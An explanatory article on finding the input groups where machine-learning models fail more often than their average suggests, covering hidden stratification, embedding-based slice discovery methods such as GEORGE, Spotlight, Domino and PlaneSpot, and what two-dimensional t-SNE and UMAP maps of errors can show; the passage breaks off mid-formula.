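# Finding failure modes in machine-learning models with clusters and maps of their errors

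## What do these tools look for, and what do they start from?

Slice discovery and error mapping are methods for finding the kinds of input on which a machine-learning model fails more often than its average score suggests. They start from an ordinary test, in which a model has produced outputs for thousands of examples with known correct answers. The methods group similar examples and look for groups with high error rates. Engineers use them on image classifiers, detectors that find cars and pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, medical imaging models and, more recently, large language models.

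An *instance* is one test example, with its correct answer and the model's output. An *error* is an instance whose output is wrong, and what counts as wrong depends on the task. A classifier's output is wrong if its label differs from the correct one. An object detector draws a box around each object, such as a car, and the box commonly counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Free-text answers from a language model need a checking procedure, which can itself make mistakes.

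### A weakness that the average hides

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of vehicles into ten types, and test it on 1,000 images, 100 of each type. It gets 920 right. Fifty of the photographs show the vehicle at night, and on those it does badly:

| Group | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| All others | 950 | 50 | 94.7% |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 80 | 92% |

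Night images make up 5% of the test set and 37.5% of the errors. They have little effect on overall accuracy because each group counts towards it in proportion to its size. The classifier fails on 60% of night images, but if it did as well on them as on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by less than three points, to 94.7%. Another classifier with 80 errors spread evenly over all conditions would have the same overall accuracy as this one.

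The usual next step is a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each correct class and a column for each predicted class, in which each cell counts how often the model gave that answer for that class. Here the matrix doesn't reveal the problem with night images, because it sorts errors by vehicle type and not by lighting. Suppose each vehicle type has five night images, of which the classifier gets three wrong, and 95 others, of which it gets five wrong. Every row then contains 8 errors in 100 images, so every type scores 92%. Even if most of the night errors were buses mistaken for lorries, a developer reading the matrix would conclude that the model has trouble with buses.

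The same thing happens in medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test cases for drains and scored the two groups separately. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated ones, for whom the condition can be fatal.

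A *slice* is a subset of the data, such as "photos taken at night" or "collapsed lungs without a drain". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for a slice worth reporting. The model must do markedly worse on it, and it must be *coherent*, meaning that its members fit one concept a person can understand. How much worse is a matter of choice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the accuracy on the slice from the average accuracy and requires the gap to exceed a threshold, for example 20 percentage points. For the night images the gap is 92 − 40 = 52 points. *Domino* compares the slice with everything outside it, which gives 54.7 points, and sets its threshold at 10. The night slice passes on either definition. A slice with a gap of 12 points would pass the 10-point threshold but fail the 20-point one, so two tools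 can give different answers about whether a model has a weakness, even when given the same outputs.

### When nobody has written "night" on the photographs

When every photograph is tagged for lighting, a developer can compute a model's accuracy for each tag without any special method. But such tags are expensive to collect and often incomplete. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car hidden behind a tree, which a list of weather and lighting labels does not cover. In medical imaging, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the similar point that the failures that matter in the clinic often do not match the patient and scanner data that developers happen to have.

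Besides costing money, tagging photographs for lighting requires somebody to suspect first that lighting matters. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) lists age, pose, background and lighting as attributes that might matter to a vision model, and describes foreseeing them all as extremely difficult. Combinations add to the difficulty, because twenty yes-or-no tags define over a million of them, most with no images.

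In the night example, the developer could probably find the weakness just by looking at the errors. Thirty of the 80 are dark, and a person paging through them would likely notice. The radiologist found the missing drains this way. Looking works less well with tens of thousands of images and several overlapping weaknesses, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a reviewer may miss a rare but dangerous group. Errors are also hard to interpret on their own. If three in eight are dark, that means little until the developer knows how many of the correctly classified images are dark too.

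### Why clusters might stand in for labels

An *embedding* is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents an instance, made so that instances alike in some respect lie close together. It can come from the model under test or from a separate model. A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and the values in its last hidden layer, just before the final answer, can serve as the embedding. For one of their image models, d'Eon and colleagues used 512 numbers per face. A separate model is trained on other data and turns images or text into general-purpose vectors.

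A *cluster* is a group of instances that an algorithm or a person has put together because their embeddings are close. Ideally, night photographs will be close to one another even though nobody labeled them as such. A *slice discovery algorithm* relies on this. It takes the embeddings, the correct answers and the model's outputs, and searches without group labels for coherent groups where the model makes many errors.

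*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument for the hope, at least when the embedding comes from the model under test. The model's final answer is a fixed function of the last-layer vector, so if the vectors of night buses and day buses had the same distribution, the model would be equally accurate on both. If it is much less accurate on night buses, the two distributions must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable the two groups are.

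The argument guarantees only that the two groups differ in some way. The only difference might be that night buses lie closer to the lorries, mixed in with every other bus that resembles a lorry. An algorithm would then find a cluster of hard buses, but nothing that separates the night buses from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the more general point that training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as lighting or scanner settings. The guarantee doesn't hold at all if the embedding comes from another model.

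Early results were mixed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simple clustering algorithm on the collapsed-lung cases and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the clustering had largely separated cases with drains from cases without them, a distinction missing from the labels. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same procedure did little to separate images with metal hardware from those without it. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

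A cluster is therefore a group of examples whose vectors are close together, while a slice is a group that fits a description, and the two can overlap without being the same. For the vehicle classifier, an algorithm might return a cluster of 60 images, 42 of night streets and 18 of underground car parks, and a person would have to decide whether to describe it as "night" or "dark". A cluster's error rate can also mislead. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) points out that these algorithms look for errors, so one might return only the misclassified members of a group. A cluster of the 30 misclassified night images would suggest an accuracy of zero, when the true accuracy on night images is 40%.

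### From vectors to a tested statement

Most of the tools follow, with variations, a sequence of six steps.

1. Embed every instance as a vector.
2. Group the instances whose vectors, and usually whose errors, are alike.
3. Draw the vectors as points on a flat map.
4. Inspect the groups, looking at the actual images or texts.
5. State a hypothesis in words about where the model underperforms.
6. Test the hypothesis on instances that played no part in finding it.

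The map in the third step is a *projection*. An algorithm assigns two coordinates to each vector of several hundred numbers, keeping neighbouring vectors close together where possible. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) shows 196,630 wine reviews this way, each as a dot that the user can click to read the review. The map is an approximation, because two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances among such long vectors. Some tools also reduce the vectors to fewer numbers before grouping them, instead of after.

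People inspect a model mostly by making comparisons. In the user studies that *VibE* (2025) reports, every participant compared the model's predictions with the correct answers, poorly handled samples with well handled ones, and a subgroup's scores with those of the whole dataset. The result should be a sentence describing the failure, because an engineering team can't do anything definite with a folder of sixty photographs. Johnson and colleagues imagine a team that reads "the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy environments" and then collects snowy footage or holds back the product in regions with snow. If the sentence is false, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the wrong group may even make the model worse on others.

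The sixth step is therefore to test the hypothesis on new data. For the vehicle classifier, the hypothesis "it underperforms on photos taken at night" can be tested on new night photographs, chosen because they fit the description, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right. Johnson and colleagues did this for hypotheses that their study participants wrote. They retrieved images that seemed to match each description, kept up to the first 40 that they confirmed by eye, and computed the model's accuracy on them. If accuracy on 40 new night photographs is again near 40%, the developer has good reason to call this a *failure mode*, a recurring kind of failure that also appears on new instances of the same kind. Some researchers define the term more strictly. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for failures that share an error mechanism or underlying cause, which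 accuracy on new photographs alone cannot establish.

### How the field got here

People visualized classifier results before anyone clustered errors. A confusion matrix records a classifier's final decisions but not the probabilities behind them, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless case. In 2014, Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues tried to fix this in *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*. They found that for about 8% of 10,992 handwritten digits, the correct answer was the classifier's second guess, which suggested that small adjustments could correct many of these errors.

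By 2018 several systems had linked such summaries to individual instances. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) connected a confusion matrix to a viewer, so that selecting a block of cells showed the images in it. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017), a tool for Facebook's engineers, showed a projection beside single instances and subsets. Users still had to define each subset, for instance all questions that begin with "What is", so they had to suspect that subset first. *Manifold* (2018) described the work as a loop of hypothesis, reasoning and verification, which corresponds to the later half of the six steps. The wider field grew quickly, and the survey *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) selected 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, with the yearly number rising.

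The slice discovery algorithms of 2020 to 2022 had the computer, rather than a person, make the first guess about where a model fails. Sohoni and colleagues clustered the images within each class and used the clusters as substitute labels for retraining the model. d'Eon and colleagues searched for single regions of high error instead of dividing the whole dataset. Eyuboglu and colleagues embedded images and text in the same space, so their method could both find a slice and propose a description of it. Plumb and colleagues grouped images by their position on a two-dimensional map.

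Some earlier work also covered text. In 2021, d'Eon and colleagues found a region of Spanish product reviews that a sentiment classifier trained on English consistently took for negative. Researchers began applying these methods to large language models in earnest in 2025 and 2026. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm during the search whether a given text belongs to the suspected slice. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues had a language model diagnose about 7,000 failures from 83 models and 35 datasets and sort them into 17 categories. Free-text answers, unlike image labels, can be wrong for unrelated reasons even when the questions are similar, so Huang, Jiang and colleagues embed a description of the error along with the question. *FailureScope* (2026) relies less on the text and groups tasks mainly by which models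 fail on them.

The newest work concerns agents, which are language models that act over many steps with software tools. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations and grouped them by suspected cause. As part of the search, they also test whether a failure comes from the agent's behaviour or from the original task. For example, if an agent computes a result but stops without saving the file, their system writes new tasks that also require a saved file but differ in subject and format, and runs the same agent on them. If there are at least three such tasks, they attribute the error to the agent's behaviour when it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and to the original task when it never recurs.

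## How are errors sorted into groups?

Clustering algorithms work on vectors, so the groups they can find depend first on how the instances are converted to vectors. The user must also choose whether to cluster every instance or only the errors, and how much weight to give errors relative to the image's appearance. The best-known methods date from 2020 to 2023 and differ mostly in these choices.

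### Which embedding?

The vectors used to group errors usually come from either the last layer of the model under test or an outside model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its description similar vectors. The choice affects which images are close together. In the vehicle classifier's last layer, a bus photographed at night is near whatever the classifier tends to confuse it with, perhaps a lorry in daylight. In CLIP's vectors, it is probably near other night photographs, because people often mention the dark when they caption such pictures.

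Each source of vectors also leaves out some information. Training may have removed most information about how dark an image is from the classifier's last layer, and CLIP's vectors contain nothing about the classifier. If the classifier fails on a faint pattern that one camera adds to its pictures, and captions never mention such patterns, the affected images may be scattered across CLIP's space.

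Sohoni and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding on photographs of celebrities. Their hair-colour classifier did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. Clustering the classifier's own activations put 88% of the blond men into one cluster, but they were only 14% of its members. With vectors from BiT, a general-purpose image network, the best cluster held 68% of the blond men, and they were 93% of its members. On the other three datasets, the classifier's own activations worked better than the BiT vectors. For example, when the researchers removed most of the 8s from a set of handwritten digits, clustering the BiT vectors never put the remaining 8s in a separate cluster.

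The celebrity result isn't quite a fair test of the activations, because the procedure first reduced them to a single number per image. Plumb and colleagues later drew a two-dimensional map from the activations of a hair-colour classifier, and the blond men stood out clearly. So the activations, at least in their classifier, contained the information needed to pick out this group, and the earlier experiment probably lost it by reducing each image's activations to one number.

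Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on nearly a thousand image classifiers with known weak slices. They took the ten images that the algorithm placed most firmly in a slice and counted how many belonged to the known one. CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the data but has no bearing on it. This is probably because a classifier that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent drains somewhere, so its activations tend to separate images with and without them, whereas it has no such reason to represent a rare subtype that it never learned to recognise.

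An outside model's usefulness also depends on how closely its training data match the images being grouped. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to produce poor vectors for chest X-rays, so they trained replacements on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. This can work only if the reports mention the features that matter. Plumb and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, using classifiers in which they had planted weaknesses. Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, found 64% of the weaknesses on average with CLIP's vectors and 80% with the classifier's own activations.

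A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually can't read its hidden layers, so it has to group the errors using an embedding from a different model.

### All instances, or only the errors?

Someone who wants to know where a model fails may be tempted to set the correct outputs aside and cluster the errors alone. The trouble is that errors pile up wherever there are many instances, even if the model does well there. Suppose that 600 of the 950 daytime photographs in the vehicle test show city streets, and that 25 of the 50 daytime errors are among them:

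| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of all images | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 37.5% |
| Daytime streets | 600 | 25 | 4.2% | 60% | 31.3% |
| Other daytime | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 35% | 31.3% |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 100% | 100% |

An algorithm that receives only the 80 errors may well return two dense groups of similar size, the night photographs and the streets. Its input doesn't show that one group matters more than the other. The street errors are close together because street photographs in general are close together. The classifier gets only 4.2% of street photographs wrong, about half its average error rate, so a developer who collected more of them to fix the "street problem" would be working on something the classifier already does well.

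Clustering all 1,000 instances gives the total number in each cluster, which is needed to calculate its error rate. But a small group of failures can go unnoticed in a large cluster of successes, so most methods that cluster all the instances also use the errors in some way to separate failures from successes.

A failure pattern can consist only of errors and still depend on the correct instances. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, link two instances if each is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. They then delete every instance that the model classified correctly. Any connected group of at least M errors that remains is a failure pattern.

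The method links instances before it deletes the correct ones, so correct instances take up places among each error's k nearest neighbours. Suppose the errors are spread evenly within each group of the vehicle test. With k = 10, a street error has on average 0.4 other errors among its ten nearest neighbours, so few links survive and no large group forms, while a night error has about six. With k = 100, a street error has about four. Some of those links won't be mutual, but the 25 street errors could well join into one group, which would count as a "pattern" because the definition doesn't check the error rate.

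Being connected is also a loose requirement, because one error can link to a second, and the second to a third that looks nothing like the first. Nguyen and Nguyen mention a stricter rule, under which every error in a group must link to every other.

Concentrating on errors makes sense for their own problem, which was different. Their data was unlabeled, each label took an expert's time, and they wanted to find clumps of errors with as few labels as possible. Errors alone can also be the right input when the aim is to sort failures by type, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did for language models.

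Taking only the worst errors doesn't help much either. The usual measure of how bad an error is, the *loss*, grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. d'Eon and colleagues looked at the product reviews on which a sentiment classifier had the highest loss and found almost nothing but mislabelled data, such as scathing reviews with a high star rating.

### PlaneSpot, step by step

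An obvious way to make clustering take errors into account is to append each instance's loss to its embedding and run an ordinary clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that this often misses the slices where the model performs poorly, probably because the loss is a single number added to an embedding of several hundred and so has little effect on the clusters. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses this by reducing the embedding to two dimensions.

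1. Take all the test images of one class, say the buses. Record the classifier's last-layer activations for each image and its confidence that the image shows a bus. Since every image does show a bus, low confidence means an error or a near miss.
2. Reduce the activations to two coordinates with scvis, a technique from biology for telling cell types apart, and rescale both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
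3. Give each image the vector [x, y, w × confidence], where w is a weight that the user sets.
4. Fit a *Gaussian mixture* to these vectors. This describes the points as a number of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread, and assigns each image to the cloud that most probably produced it.
5. Repeat the fit with different numbers of clouds and keep the number that the Bayesian information criterion favours.
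6. Rank the resulting clusters by error rate × number of errors.

Plumb and colleagues used w = 0.025, so going from full confidence to none moves a point by only a fortieth of the map's width. Even this small shift can put errors and successes into different clouds, because a cloud can be wide in x and y but very thin in the third direction, confidence. In a tuning run on synthetic images, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted weaknesses with w = 0 and 95% with w = 0.025.

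The Bayesian information criterion in the fifth step is p ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of images, p is the number of parameters in the mixture, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the mixture makes the observed points. Lower values are better. More clouds allow a closer fit, but they also increase p and so raise the first term. If each cloud may have any elliptical shape, one more cloud in three dimensions adds ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its spread and one for its share of the points. With 1,000 images, the extra cloud lowers the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35. A low value indicates a good description of where the points lie, but it doesn't show whether the clouds separate one failure mode from another.

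PlaneSpot scores each cluster by multiplying its error rate by its number of errors. A cluster with 20 images and 12 errors scores 0.60 × 12 = 7.2, and one with 100 images and 30 errors scores 0.30 × 30 = 9.0, so the larger cluster ranks higher although its error rate is half as high. Ranking by error rate alone would favour tiny clusters. A cluster of three images that are all wrong would rank first, but it scores only 3 under PlaneSpot's rule. Ranking by number of errors alone would favour big clusters such as the street scenes, which score only 0.042 × 25, or about 1, under the same rule.

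PlaneSpot found 85% of the planted weaknesses when Plumb and colleagues kept two coordinates, 66% when they kept 8, and 53% when they kept 16. Keeping only two distorts distances, but clustering tends to be easier in few dimensions, and here that seems to have outweighed the loss of information.

### GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino

Johnson and colleagues describe PlaneSpot and Domino as error-aware clustering. GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and colleagues, does not use the model's errors to form clusters. For each class, it takes the last-layer activations, reduces them with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and fits a Gaussian mixture. The clusters were meant as labels for retraining the model.

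On two of the four datasets, though, GEORGE replaced the UMAP coordinates with a single number for how far an image lies to one side of the boundary between the two classes. Sohoni and colleagues admit that this comes close to just picking out the images the model got wrong or nearly wrong. The clusters were mixed as a result. In one test, the classifier had to tell water birds from land birds and did badly on water birds photographed on land. The best cluster contained 91% of these images, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. A retraining algorithm can still use such a cluster, but a person will struggle to describe it when four in five of its images are irrelevant, an objection that Plumb and colleagues raise.

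The clusters could be much cleaner with UMAP. Among benign skin lesions, GEORGE separated images with a brightly coloured patch from those without one. In 70% of runs, it also split off a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. GEORGE found these harder cases without any information about biopsies, and the classifier did worse on them.

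Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues published in 2021, searches for a ball-shaped region of the embedding space where the average loss is as high as possible. If the region has its centre at μ, an instance with vector xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge and 0 from the edge outwards, and a larger τ means a smaller region. Writing ℓᵢ for the loss of instance i, the algorithm chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss

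Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S.

Without the condition on S, the best region would shrink to the one instance with the highest loss. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find another region, the algorithm lowers each instance's loss according to its weight in the region just found, then repeats the search.

Spotlight doesn't treat the classes separately, so it can find problems that run across them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found one region containing many kinds of tools and another containing dogs. The general category of these images was obvious, but the exact label was difficult. GEORGE's clustering step failed on the same data because it had to split classes of only 50 images each. However, the loss doesn't show which class was mistaken for which, so a Spotlight region can mix buses classified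 as lorries with lorries classified as buses.

Domino (2022) keeps track of the direction. Like PlaneSpot it fits a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, but each cloud also has its own distribution of correct answers and its own distribution of model predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit the mixture by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data that belongs to cloud j. The other three factors are the probabilities that cloud j assigns to the embedding zᵢ, the correct answer yᵢ and the model's answer ŷᵢ. A cloud fits its members well if they lie close together and share both a correct answer and a model answer, as buses mistaken for lorries would.

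The exponent γ sets how much the answers count relative to the embedding. Domino usually uses γ = 10, which is less extreme than it looks because small differences in fit multiply across the embedding. The method first reduces long embeddings to 128 numbers. If cloud A fits an image 5% better than cloud B on each of those numbers, its combined advantage is a factor of 1.05¹²⁸, or about 515. Suppose that cloud B makes the model's answer twice as probable as cloud A does, and that the clouds are otherwise equal. With γ = 1, B's advantage on the answer is only a factor of 2, so the image goes to A. With γ = 10, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the image goes to B. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

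Domino fits 25 clouds and returns those in which the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of correct answers. This difference can be small even when the error rate is high. If half of a cloud is buses mistaken for lorries and the other half is lorries mistaken for buses, both distributions are half bus and half lorry, so the difference is zero although every answer is wrong. Domino makes such clouds less likely by starting each cloud from a single cell of the confusion matrix. With two classes, each of the four cells gets at least six clouds. With ten classes, as in the vehicle test, there are 100 cells for 25 clouds, so most kinds of mistake start without one.

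To describe a slice in words, Domino averages the vectors in it, subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose vector best matches the result. For a slice of buses at night, subtracting the average bus vector should leave a vector close to the one for "night".

### Putting coherence into the objective

None of these methods measures coherence. They look for instances that lie near a common centre and leave it to a person to discover whether a description fits them. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tried to make coherence something the algorithm can maximise. They link every instance to its ten nearest neighbours and define the *manifold compactness* of a group S as

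MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the ten nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the group, so it lies between 0 and 10. The name comes from the idea that data such as photographs lie along a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger embedding space. A long, bent group can be just as compact as a round one, because only immediate neighbours count.

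Measures based on spread can be misleading because a narrower group can vary more than the broader group that contains it. In the celebrity photographs, the vectors of blond men had a variance of 39.6, compared with 36.2 for all blond people. Compactness, by contrast, always rose when Yu and colleagues moved from a broader group to a narrower one by sex or hair colour.

Their algorithm gives every instance a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

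Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

The sum on the left rewards high loss. The double sum rewards choosing neighbours together, and λ sets how much that counts. The limit α is the largest share of the n instances that the slice may contain, and the algorithm returns the αn instances with the largest weights. To find further slices, the user removes the slice just found and runs the algorithm again.

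The formula needs a loss but no class probabilities, so it also works for object detectors, which Domino and PlaneSpot can't handle. Yu and colleagues applied it to a detector for driving scenes. Judging by the sample they show, the slice it found for pedestrians consisted of night scenes. The detector's average precision, a standard detection score, was 53.8% on that slice and 71.4% overall.

On the blond faces, the new method's slice had a compactness of 8.1, compared with 6.1 for Domino's. The sampled faces in the new slice were all male, while Domino's included a good number of women. The higher compactness is weak evidence by itself because the method is designed to maximise it, but the method also recovered known slices better than its predecessors in a benchmark. The trade-off is that its slice had a smaller share of errors than Spotlight's, which was less compact. The model's accuracy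 was 33.8% on the new slice and 26.3% on Spotlight's. Compactness also depends on the embedding. If CLIP's vectors for the affected images aren't close together, the images won't form a compact group, even if the model has a real weakness on them.

### How many groups, and how small?

All of these methods need a setting for the number of groups or the minimum group size, and the results change with it. Suppose an algorithm must return one group of a fixed size from the vehicle test. With a size of 5, it might return five night buses that the classifier took for lorries. The error rate would be 100%, but the developer would see only a small part of the night problem. With a size of 100, the group must include at least 50 daytime photographs, which have nothing to do with that problem. If the classifier does as well on those as on daytime photographs generally, the error rate falls to about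 33%.

d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest regions were too selective to show any common theme and the largest took in too much. They settled on 2% for images, which a person can scan quickly, and 5% for other data. Yu and colleagues saw much the same on the blond faces. With α at 0.5% of the data, the slice had a compactness of just 1.0. At 5% it had 8.1. At 30% it was still fairly compact, but the model's accuracy on it had climbed to 67.7%, not far below the overall 76.4%. In Nguyen and Nguyen's definition, raising the minimum M can only keep the number of failure patterns the same or reduce it, so M amounts to a choice about how much evidence a pattern needs.

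There may not be one right minimum group size, even for a single model. Plumb and colleagues ran Spotlight with minimums of 1% and 2% and found the same share of planted weaknesses with both, but how well Spotlight found broad and narrow weaknesses differed considerably between the two settings. A developer whose model has both kinds would have to run the search more than once.

The number of clusters causes similar trouble. Sohoni and colleagues retrained their digit classifier with different numbers of clusters per class and measured its accuracy on the digit it handled worst:

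| Clusters per class | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

Ordinary training gave 93.9%, so using a hundred clusters was worse than using none. Sohoni and colleagues attributed this to clusters too fragmented to mean much. They had also noticed the opposite problem, that standard clustering often missed small groups even when these were well separated from the rest.

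GEORGE therefore chooses the number in two stages. It tries 2 to 10 clusters and keeps the version with the best *silhouette score*, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Then it splits each cluster into five and keeps a piece only if it is large enough and its points have a better silhouette score than they had before the split. The score is an imperfect guide. On the celebrity photographs, it was lower for the BiT vectors than for the classifier's activations, although the BiT clusters matched the blond men far better.

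PlaneSpot is particularly prone to merging separate groups. Plumb and colleagues examined ten tests in which it had put many images from different planted weaknesses into one cluster. In eight of them, the weaknesses were easy to tell apart by eye on the two-dimensional map, so the error came from the clustering rather than the embedding. Clustering can also split a single weakness. One model had trouble with ties that no person was wearing, and pictures of cats in ties lay far from the other examples, so a clustering algorithm would probably put them in a separate group that a person would have to join to the rest. Some small weaknesses appeared on the maps only as a few outlying points, which a clustering method that fits bell-shaped clouds to the data is likely to miss.

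Researchers can tune these settings on planted weaknesses because they know what the algorithm should find, but a developer with a real model doesn't know this. Yu and colleagues partly solve this problem for λ by searching for a slice in one half of the data and measuring its accuracy and compactness in the other half. Among the values of λ that give a slice at least 15 points less accurate than the whole, they choose the one whose slice is most compact. They had no such procedure for the size limit α and chose it based on experience.

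## What can be read from a two-dimensional map of errors?

A person can look for groups by eye on a two-dimensional map of the instances, often with the errors in red, instead of relying on a clustering algorithm. People also notice the sizes of the groups and the distances between them, but the usual methods for drawing these maps preserve little of that information.

The oldest common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the two directions along which the vectors vary most and plots each instance's position along them. The resulting map is easy to interpret but often shows little. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each embedded as 768 numbers. The first two directions account for less than 7% of the variance, and the PCA map is a blur. Two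 newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, produce many distinct clusters from the same vectors, for topics such as mathematics and video games. Both methods are designed to keep neighbours together rather than to preserve most distances.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, dates from 2008. It first turns the distances between vectors into neighbour weights, called affinities, and then arranges dots on a plane so that their affinities match as well as possible. If xᵢ is the vector of instance i, the weight of instance j as a neighbour of i is

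p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every instance except i. For each i the weights add up to 1.

The width σᵢ determines how fast the weights fall with distance. t-SNE chooses it separately for each instance to match a setting called the *perplexity*, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours. The perplexity is defined as 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the weights. If 30 neighbours have equal weight and all other instances have none, H is log₂ 30 and the perplexity is 30. An instance in a crowded region therefore gets a smaller σᵢ than one in a sparse region, so that both have about the same effective number of neighbours.

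The weight of j for i can differ from the weight of i for j. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of instances n, which gives the input affinity

Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

On the map, where instance i has the position yᵢ, the output affinity is

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different instances. The expression 1/(1 + d²) comes from Student's t-distribution, hence the t in the name, and it falls slowly. At a distance of 3 it is 0.1, whereas the bell curve exp(−d²) in the older SNE method gives about 0.0001. Neighbours can therefore sit some way apart on the map at little cost, which keeps the dots from crowding together.

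Starting from an initial layout, t-SNE moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities,

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

Each pair's term is multiplied by Pᵢⱼ, so placing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence a lot. For a pair with Pᵢⱼ near zero, the term is almost zero wherever the two dots are. Such pairs still repel each other, because the values of Q must add up to 1, and placing these pairs close together leaves less of that total for neighbours. But once the two dots are well apart, moving them further apart changes the divergence little. The result also depends on the initial layout, since the search can settle in different local minima.

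UMAP, a method from 2018, builds a graph that links each instance to its nearest neighbours and lays it out on the plane. In both methods, neighbours attract each other and all dots repel each other. The main difference, as de Bodt and colleagues explain, is that UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter and look more distinct.

### What a clustered plot proves

If the data contain clusters that are roughly round and far enough apart, t-SNE will show them. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved a general version of this in 2018, in which the number of clusters can grow with the size of the dataset. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) adds a proof for a fixed number of clusters, which is closer to the case of a developer who expects a handful of weaknesses.

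A developer cannot infer from a clustered t-SNE plot alone that the data are clustered. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data without clusters can also produce such a plot.

They measure separation with the silhouette score. For an instance i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The instance's score is

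(b − a) / max(a, b),

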